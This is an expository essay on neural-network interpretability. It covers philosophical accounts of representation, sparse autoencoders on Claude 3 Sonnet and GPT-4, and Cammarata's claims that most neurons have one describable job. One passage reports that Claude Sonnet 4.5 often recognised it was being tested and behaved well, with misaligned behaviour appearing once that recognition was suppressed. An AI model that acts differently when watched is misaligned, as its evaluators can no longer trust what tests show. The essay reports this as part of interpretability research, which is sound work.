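A digital gauge meets the conditions on marks because its reading is always definite, but a gauge with a needle fails them because there are endless positions between any two. Standard musical scores come close to meeting all five conditions. English has distinct letters and words, but it fails the conditions on meaning because "cape" can be a piece of land or a piece of clothing, and "man" and "doctor" apply to some of the same people. Pictures fail the conditions on both marks and meaning.

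Stored weights do well on the first two conditions because of how computers store numbers. In a 16-bit format, each weight is one of at most 65,536 patterns of ones and zeros, and a computer can always identify which one. As mathematical quantities, weights would be like positions of the needle, because there is always another number between any two.

Whether weights meet the other conditions depends on what they are supposed to stand for. If they stand for numbers, they nearly meet them. Published standards assign a number to almost every pattern, and the main flaw is that common formats have two patterns for zero. Anyone with the standard can therefore read a weight file as a table of numbers.

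A weight fails as a symbol for a part of the computation. The number 1 appears in four of the six places in the original two-neuron network and has a different role in each. Specifying the place as well as the number doesn't help, because the rescaled network has a 4 in the same role where the original has a 1.

One could also treat the whole weight file as a single long character that stands for the function the network computes. Together with the architecture, the file determines that function, just as a score determines which performances are of the work. But Goodman also requires each performance to determine the score, and a function does not determine the weights. The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be arranged in about 4 × 10^2567 orders without changing the function, and some rescalings of the weights also leave it unchanged.

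This is not enough to show that weights are unreadable, because English fails some of the same conditions and people can read it. The letter "a" in "cape" doesn't stand for anything by itself either. Perhaps individual weights are like letters, and features or circuits are like words. However, English words keep roughly the same meanings from one book to the next, so a person who has learned the language can read a new book. Networks don't share a convention like this. A second network with the same architecture may detect dogs with different neurons, so researchers would have to check or rebuild any dictionary they made for the first.

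Activations are a better candidate than weights in this respect, because researchers could in principle work out a dictionary of a finished model's features once and use it on millions of inputs.

### Made for a purpose, and made to be recognised

Books and musical scores are also artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the usual philosophical definition of an artefact as an object that someone made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. This excludes the shavings from a wood carving, which the carver did not set out to make; a stick thrown for a dog, which nobody modified; and scraps of idly torn paper, which have no purpose.

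Randall Dipert defines an artefact more strictly in *Artifacts, art works, and agency*. He calls a stone that someone picks up and uses as a hammer an instrument, and a stone shaped for hammering a tool. An artefact is a tool whose maker also intended people to recognise it as a tool, such as a claw hammer with its standard shape. Dipert bases the whole theory on agents and their intentions.

An ordinary computer program fits this definition well. The programmer chooses each instruction, may name a variable "distance", and often adds comments for colleagues who will change the code. Another programmer can usually use these to tell what a given line is for.

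A trained network as a whole also fits. Engineers made it on purpose, and they distribute it under a name and in a standard file format so that other people know what it is. But although engineers designed the training, nobody decided that the network should contain a dog neuron or gave that neuron a form that would help others recognise its function. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers the principle that an object is an artefact if and only if it has an author, and allows for several authors. It also notes that people do not usually call every product of someone's actions an artefact. By that standard, a team of engineers could have authored a model without having authored its dog neuron.

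Unlike the wood shavings, which are a mere by-product, the neuron helps the network do what the engineers wanted. It is more like a trait of a domesticated plant. People bred seedless grapes by choosing which vines to propagate, without having to design or understand the genes responsible. The anthropologist Dan Sperber uses seedless grapes to argue that there is no sharp line between natural and cultural functions. He concludes that the term "artefact" has no useful definition, because intention, modification and function all come in degrees. For example, a garden path that people have worn by walking may be identical to one that somebody made deliberately by walking up and down.

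If being an artefact in Dipert's sense is a matter of degree, engineers could bring a network's internals closer to it by training the network so that each neuron had one job and arranging the neurons so that other people could recognise those jobs. The internals still wouldn't communicate in Grice's sense. People can recognise what a claw hammer is for, but the manufacturer isn't telling them anything by it, except perhaps that it is a hammer.

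### Content that depends on the outside world

So far, the dog neuron has been easy to label because its inputs are pictures and people know what the pictures show. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that what an AI system's states are about depends on facts like these, which are outside the system. In their opening example, a bank's AI system called SmartCredit gives a customer, Lucie, a low credit score, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. They ask what makes SmartCredit's output a statement about Lucie and her credit.

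Their answer comes from externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the head. People can use a historical figure's name correctly while knowing almost nothing true about that figure, because a chain of earlier speakers connects them to the person. Cappelen and Dever call content "environmental and sociological". They compare it to the value of a coin, which nobody could discover by examining the metal. In their view, we won't find content in a system's internal structure, and we don't need to know that structure to explain what the system means.

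A vending machine shows more clearly how content can change while the internals stay the same. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a coin detector, built in the United States, that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Sometimes a worthless slug also puts it into that state, which people call an error. The detector cannot distinguish US quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because US mints struck the balboas on the same stock. If someone moves the machine to Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa becomes correct and accepting a US quarter becomes a mistake, the reverse of what held in the United States.

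An engineer who took the detector apart before and after the journey would find no change. Dennett agrees with the philosopher Ruth Millikan that the machine's first acceptance of a balboa counts as a correct detection if the local soft-drink company chose the machine to detect balboas. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although later ones may acquire a meaning once people begin to rely on them. Several philosophers, including Fodor and Dretske, accept this for machines but hold that human thoughts have a meaning that does not depend on anyone's use of them. Dennett thinks the same rules of interpretation apply to people. If he is right, a network's states are not inferior to human thoughts merely because the content of those states depends on their surroundings.

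The two-neuron network also has no fixed subject matter. Its output is a distance if its inputs are positions on a road, a difference in wealth if they are two people's bank balances, and a length of time if they are dates. The weights are identical in each case, and every ablation would give the same numbers, so inspecting the internals is not enough to know what the network's states are about. Sometimes it isn't necessary either. A bank employee can know from how the bank set up and uses SmartCredit that its output is a credit score.

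This argument works best for outputs. According to the *Philosophical Quarterly* review of *Making AI Intelligible*, the book starts from the premise that the outputs of AI systems seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human statements, and asks how they get those contents. People outside the system use its outputs, which helps give the outputs meaning. Nobody outside the image network uses the activation of its dog neuron, which goes only to other neurons. Cappelen and Dever call it tempting to say that the internals are irrelevant, but they do not claim to have proved it, and they concede that internal states may contribute to meaning.

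### Why it still helps to look inside

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) probably give the best reply, although they were arguing against a different claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). This hypothesis holds that large models trained on different data come to resemble one another internally because they are all approximating the same underlying reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs two models treat as similar. If one model has similar activations for a cat and a dog but different ones for a cat and a lorry, researchers check whether the other does too. The match improves as models get larger and better, even between models trained on text and models trained on images.

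Landau and Keren object that a match of this kind does not show what either model represents, and may not even show much convergence. They cite Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported matches disappeared, though some local similarities remained.

The deeper difficulty is Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. An activation that occurs with dogs also occurs with dog-shaped patterns of light, certain patterns of pixels and the occasional horse, so we cannot tell from correlation alone which of these it represents. Landau and Keren think the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system does with the activation.

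For example, suppose that later layers use the dog neuron only to choose which breed of dog to name. Its activity on a badly lit horse is then plausibly an error, because everything the network does next would be wrong for a horse. If later layers instead use the neuron only to separate four-legged animals from birds, its activity on the horse causes no mistake, and "dog" was probably too narrow a label. A record of when the neuron is active would not show which is true, so researchers would have to trace its connections. For this reason, Landau and Keren regard mechanistic analysis as essential for understanding what language models represent.

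History can still matter under this reply. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing Swampman, an exact copy of a man. If content depends on evolutionary history, Swampman's thoughts are not about anything, even though his brain is identical to the original's. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that these thoughts have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire some as Swampman learned from feedback. Landau and Keren think this supports the case for content in language models, which have no evolutionary history but do learn.

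On Shea's view, two identical weight files could also differ in content. If a random number generator happened to produce the weights of the dog network, the dog neuron would not yet represent dogs, and no experiment on the internals could reveal this. Cappelen and Dever are right to that extent. The objection is less serious in practice, because developers know that they trained their models and usually have records of how, which researchers can combine with what they find inside.

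Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal state or activity that carries content, from the content itself. Interpretability research is well suited to finding vehicles and their effects. It can also rule out some contents, as in the example of the four-legged animals, but researchers need to know about the model's inputs, training and use to determine which of the remaining contents is correct.

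David Lewis was more optimistic about what physical facts could show. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that Lewis set out to use complete knowledge of a man called Karl as a physical system to determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers wants something similar for AI, which he calls thought logging and which would keep a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states.

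Labels for individual features would not be enough for such a record. Chalmers points out that if features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition would not show whether the system is treating it as a fact, a goal or a supposition. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature (60 degrees) and its target (70) with states of the same general kind that have quite different roles. A list of active features, like the index of a book, therefore shows which subjects come up but not what is said about them.

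### Decipherable, readable and communicative

A thing is decipherable if investigators can work out from its form and outside evidence what it does or how it came about, and can test their answer. It does not need an author or a code. A tree trunk and the two-neuron network are both decipherable. A model can be decipherable in some parts and not in others. Further interpretability research could make more of a large model decipherable, because each tested description of a neuron or circuit adds to what investigators have worked out.

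An artefact is readable if it has distinct characters, a stable code connects them or their combinations to content, and a reader who knows the code can recover the content of a new example without a fresh investigation. The code can depend on context, as English does, and doesn't have to be as strict as a notation in Goodman's sense. A weight file is readable as a table of numbers. To make it readable as a record of what the network has learned, researchers would need a code that also worked on networks they had not used to devise it.

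A dictionary of features would be enough to make one model's activations readable if it held for every input to that model and covered how features combine into statements and what role each statement plays. Another AI model could also make the activations readable by translating them into words, if the translations were accurate. Whether anyone can produce such a dictionary is an empirical question.

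An artefact is communicative if someone makes or uses it to convey something to someone else, and relies on that person recognising the intention. Interpretability research cannot make a model communicative by discovering more about it, just as studying tree rings cannot turn a tree into a letter, because the condition concerns people's intentions. Someone could still use a model's weights to communicate, for instance by changing their last digits to spell out a message that a friend knows to look for. Publishing a model in the ordinary way is closer to showing someone Grice's photograph, because the file runs the same way whether or not the recipient thinks the developer is trying to tell them something.

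## What sparse autoencoders recover

Researchers who want to interpret a network part by part must first choose the parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The label "Korean" would usually be wrong for it, and a label listing all four kinds of text wouldn't tell anyone which one had activated the neuron in a given case.

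### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A layer with 10,000 neurons has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions chosen at random in a space that size typically overlap by about 1%, so features stored this way interfere with one another slightly. The interference adds up, so superposition works only if few features are active at once. Most features of text, such as being about tax law or knitting, are rare enough for this.

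Suppose a model has only two activations in which to represent three features, and uses these directions:

- cooking: (1, 0)
- law: (0, 1)
- computer code: (−0.6, −0.8)

Cooking at strength 2 gives the activations (2, 0), and code at strength 5 gives (−3, −4). Each of the three directions has a single meaning, but neither activation does, because the first rises for cooking and falls for code, and the second rises for law and falls for code.

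For large models superposition is still a hypothesis, and some researchers now think it was a misreading. Neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues tried training networks with so few active neurons that features could not overlap, but individual neurons still responded to more than one topic. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model can predict that context's token with certainty, but in the other three it can only give each of three tokens equal probability. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that fires in two contexts. The team stopped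 trying to build networks whose neurons each represent one feature, and looked for features in trained networks instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder gives each feature i a strength f, using its own weights w and a constant b:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

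Here x is the list of activations. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction d and adds up the results, along with another constant:

rebuilt x = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

If every direction has length 1, the loss for one list of activations is

loss = (squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The penalty term pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for this. In this example, the three directions above are both the encoder weights and the decoder directions, the constants are zero, and λ is 0.1.

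| | Code at strength 5 | Cooking at 2 and code at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (−3, −4) | (−1, −4) |
| Strength found for cooking | 0 | 0 |
| Strength found for law | 0 | 0 |
| Strength found for code | 5 | 3.8 |
| Rebuilt activations | (−3, −4) | (−2.28, −3.04) |
| Squared error | 0 | 2.56 |
| Penalty | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 2.94 |

The autoencoder recovers the code feature perfectly when it appears alone. When the cooking feature is also present, the two interfere and the encoder misses cooking, although the rebuilt activations still account for 85% of the squared size of the originals. A slower search could have found the right combination. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network cannot use.

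The penalty also makes autoencoders underestimate strengths. For code alone, a strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 5. OpenAI's interpretability team avoided the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths and setting the others to zero.

A sparse autoencoder is trained only on a model's activations, with no labels for topics such as cooking or law. People or other AI models label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

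### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One of the researchers rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, sampling weak activations as well as strong ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

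One feature responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The team also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found an Arabic feature in it whose activity correlated with that of the original Arabic feature at 0.91. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is encouraging but narrow evidence that one dictionary could work for several networks, since these two shared a design and training data.

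Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working features.

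Many of the features were more abstract than those in the small model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been given only text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

For example, the team tested a feature labeled as representing errors in code. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero. When the team held the feature high, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they held it far below zero, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. Experiments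 like these are good evidence about what a feature responds to and what it can cause. The team had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature responds when its supposed subject comes up.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in the data. The researchers estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. A dictionary can sometimes represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining others, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. Even so, *Scaling Monosemanticity* says the dictionaries probably fall orders of magnitude short of containing all the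 features in that one layer. Finding every feature in every layer with the same method would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

A common way to measure the gap is to replace the model's original activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse its predictions become. Researchers usually report the result as "loss recovered" (the "loss recovery" that Barez and colleagues list). A score of 0% means that the predictions are as bad as when those activations are all set to zero. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They warned that recovering the last few per cent might require very many more features.

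The zero baseline inflates these scores, especially for the residual stream, where setting every activation to zero ruins the model's predictions. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, inserting an autoencoder raised a model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while setting the activations to zero raised it above 10. The loss recovered was therefore at least 97%, although most of the autoencoder's features were dead. The increase of 0.18 means the model gave the correct tokens roughly a sixth less probability on average.

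A more informative measure is how much compute it would take to train a model to the degraded loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1 with an autoencoder and to 12 with the activations set to zero, the loss recovered is 99%. But if a model trained with a tenth of the compute also reaches 2.1, the autoencoder has raised the loss as much as cutting training compute by 90% would.

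In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that with this autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This suggests that much of what made GPT-4 better than a weaker model lay in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to capture. The 10% figure measures compute, however, so it doesn't mean that the dictionary lacked 90% of GPT-4's features.

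Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by slightly adjusting the language models, Google's Gemma, to work better with existing autoencoders instead of changing the autoencoders. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss, leaving a gap of between 0.01 and 0.17. These figures can't be compared directly with the GPT-4 result, which is in units of compute. The drawback for interpretation is that the autoencoder now fits the adjusted model better than the one researchers set out to understand.

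By December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind saw no sign that the error was going away. Their *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that larger dictionaries pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. The error therefore contains some real features, not just noise.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also use more features to represent concepts that smaller ones already covered, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one "San Francisco" feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

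Splitting can reveal distinctions people would not have thought to look for. In the one-layer model, the 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues suggested there might be an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary summarises and a large one shows in more detail. If so, choosing the wrong dictionary size would do little harm.

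*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) casts doubt on this. It uses a method called stitching, which compares dictionaries of different sizes to see which features in the larger one are new and which resemble features in the smaller one. An earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, describes a series of dictionaries for the small model GPT-2, ranging from 768 to nearly 100,000 features. The larger dictionaries contained new features as well as similar ones, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The 2025 paper also reports that autoencoders trained on the feature directions themselves could break them down into further interpretable pieces. For example, a feature for the Eiffel Tower might be a sum of "Paris", "tower" and "tourist attraction".

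A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its features are not necessarily more basic. The paper concludes that the choice of size is subjective and recommends trying several for each task. This doesn't conflict with the view of Williams and colleagues, who reject the idea of a single true decomposition. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to read activations by a stable code, because a dictionary of a million features gives a different description of the same activations than a dictionary of 34 million.

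Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, happens when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a network represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the dog is a poodle, so a poodle is (1, 1). An autoencoder could reconstruct this exactly with a dog feature and a poodle feature, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also reconstruct it exactly with one feature in the direction of (1, 1) at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours the lower-penalty solution, so the encoder can learn to keep the dog feature inactive on poodles.

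The dictionary then has a feature that responds to nearly every dog except poodles. People who looked at examples would label it "dog" and have no reason to suspect the exception. Anyone using it to monitor a model for dogs would miss the poodles. The Arabic feature had a similar gap. It failed to respond to several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. In both cases the missing information is elsewhere in the dictionary, but a person has to know which feature to check.

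### Results on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later decided it had measured progress badly. The team had been reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks with a clear measure of success.

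One such task was classification, which here means detecting some property of a text from a model's activations. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, directly on the activations. A sparse probe instead uses only a few features from a dictionary. The team expected sparse probes to work better on inputs unlike the training examples, because people could see what the probes relied on, but the sparse probes mostly did no better. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team mentions a partial exception from Nguyen and colleagues, who found autoencoder features better for detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English.

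Researchers have also compared autoencoders with simpler methods for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved well. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better. Other researchers disagree about how well autoencoders work for steering in general. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, cites both the paper AxBench, which found that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, and a reply arguing that autoencoders can do better.

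DeepMind's team made autoencoders a lower priority as a result, but still considers them powerful for finding things that nobody was looking for. In one project, researchers studying false answers came across features that were active on people and things the model could recall facts about. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined to give one, or decline a question it could answer. So the negative results count mainly against using a dictionary when researchers already know what they want to detect, because they can then collect examples and find the direction themselves. A dictionary is more useful when they don't yet know which concepts a model represents.

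The method also takes much less computing power than it used to. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training a dictionary of 1,048,576 features on a single graphics processor. That is the size of the smallest Sonnet dictionary, although the models involved were far smaller than Sonnet. Researchers have also begun letting AI models search for better autoencoders. A commenter on one such attempt, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, suspects that many gains of this kind are noise, because an AI model can try so many ideas that some will score well by luck.

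### Knowing the features without knowing their use

A dictionary brings a model closer to being intelligible by giving people words for what it represents. With a good label, someone can often predict which texts will activate a feature and roughly what will happen if they turn it up. Predicting how the model will use the feature in ordinary operation is harder. When people asked Sonnet about itself, the active features included ones for ghosts, robots and AI that escapes human control. Templeton and colleagues point out that the last might be active because the model is explaining that it was trained to be harmless. They write that how the model uses these features "remains unclear".

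How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to its importance. The team asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated the active features one at a time. The five that contributed most to the answer, "Sacramento", were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by strength of activation, and the California feature 97th. The team admits that it picked a favourable example, and for some other prompts the same procedure found mostly features of the input or the output.

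Even this favourable list doesn't show whether the model linked Bryant to California directly or through the Lakers. To find out, researchers have to trace how features in one layer affect features in later layers, and a single-layer dictionary doesn't include those connections.

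## How many single neurons have one describable job

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had mostly given up on labelling neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that they gave up too early. He had helped publish some of the best-known evidence that neurons are hard to read, but he now thinks most neurons have a job people can describe, so researchers can study a network directly instead of first training a second one to untangle it. Unlike with sparse autoencoders, there would be no reconstruction error, because neurons are the model's own parts, and researchers wouldn't have to choose how many there are.

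### The neuron for cats and cars

Much of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons came from InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition. If so, the pairing of cats with cars would reveal almost nothing about how the network operated, because many other pairings would have worked nearly as well.

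Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, adds that a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round things lower its activation. This is a real case of Fodor's disjunction problem. "Cat or car" and "V shape" fit the original pictures equally well, but only "V shape" predicts the response to the fireboat's spray.

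The tools of the time contributed to the mistake. Researchers used a program to build an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on so many pictures of cats and dogs that the generated images tended to fill up with whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made the program activate each neuron through the same paths in the network as real images do, and studied what lowered each neuron's activation as well as what raised it.

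In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found another well-known example, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, and their output feeds both the car and dog circuits. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

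He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same, but the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

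In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. One neuron detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for different angles, and two others detected circles. Superposition predicts that such a small layer would mix unrelated things. The result is evidence against the idea that a network starts mixing things arbitrarily as soon as it has too few neurons to represent each one separately. But the layer mostly detected curves before the cut, so it may not have had many unrelated things to mix.

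### How a neuron comes to cover several things

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts with one job and then extends it to something related, and each extension can lead to more. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

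This explanation could be a just-so story, because an imaginative person can find a path between almost any two things. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to dogs in flower fields and to broccoli. But the explanation can be tested. If it is right, copies of the model saved at different stages of training should show the neuron responding to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

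Even a correct history of this kind only partly helps predict what a model will do. It explains why a neuron responds to "do it yourself" after somebody has noticed the response, but a person who knew only about "iy" and "diy" could not have been sure what the neuron would start responding to next. A safety monitor that relied on the label "iy" would miss "do it yourself".

### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

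Cammarata's best-known figure counts poles, not neurons. The activation of a ReLU neuron such as h1 is never negative. Many current language models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, use a different kind of neuron, which computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU that turns 3 into about 2.86 and −3 into about −0.14. The neuron's activation is the SiLU of the gate multiplied by the up value, so when the gate is 3, the activation is about 5.7 for an up value of 2 and about −5.7 for an up value of −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream, so these two activations push the stream in opposite directions. The positive and negative sides of the activation are the neuron's two poles, and they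 may respond to quite different texts.

In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

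Better tools and newer models probably explain much of the difference, but the two figures also measure different things. If 10% of poles lack a single job, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one. Earlier researchers might also have called a neuron polysemantic if it had a different job at each pole.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on texts about the Titanic, 4 on other sea voyages and 1 on steam engines. Someone who counts only activations above half the maximum will find one subject. Lowering the cut-off to a quarter adds a second, and counting everything adds a third. Cammarata describes a real Titanic neuron that activates weakly on voyages and steam engines, and a Trump neuron that activates weakly on MAGA hats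 and people close to Trump. In Cammarata's experience, including weaker activations adds related subjects more often than it makes a neuron incomprehensible.

Researchers can also set the cut-off as a percentile, for example by looking at the 1% of tokens on which a neuron is most active. This works badly for a neuron that responds to one token in 10,000, because it wouldn't respond to 99% of the tokens in that sample. Cammarata prefers to trust each neuron's own range, which makes neurons harder to compare.

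Another choice is what to count as one job. Detecting closely related idioms in two languages could be one job or two. The tool can also make a single job look like several. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't reveal this because it analyzed only earlier words.

Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and, looking only at strong activations, found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has one job, since a neuron with three related jobs would also qualify. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the whole essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire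 researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His criticism seems fair for the 90% figure, which rests on judgments that other people might make differently, but less fair for the experiments on image networks.

### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, replaced some of these judgments with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

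The team first asked how many neurons matter at one time. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would give the correct tokens roughly 6% less probability on average. The experiment shows that a description can ignore weak activations without losing much of what the model does with text on average. This doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because a different set is strong on each token.

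For each strong activation of a neuron, the team then traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar causes and uses into "modes", so two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode. This method follows Landau and Keren's advice to look at what the rest of a system does with an activation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

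Finally, AI agents described neurons in plain language, and the team checked the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, another AI model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely mentions Colorado, so even the vague description "places in the western United States" would do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

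An accuracy of 95% can also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge's predictions are wrong 5% of the time, both for passages that activate it and for passages that don't. The judge would then raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. Someone who wanted to know when the neuron was active would do better to measure its activation and use the description only to interpret it.

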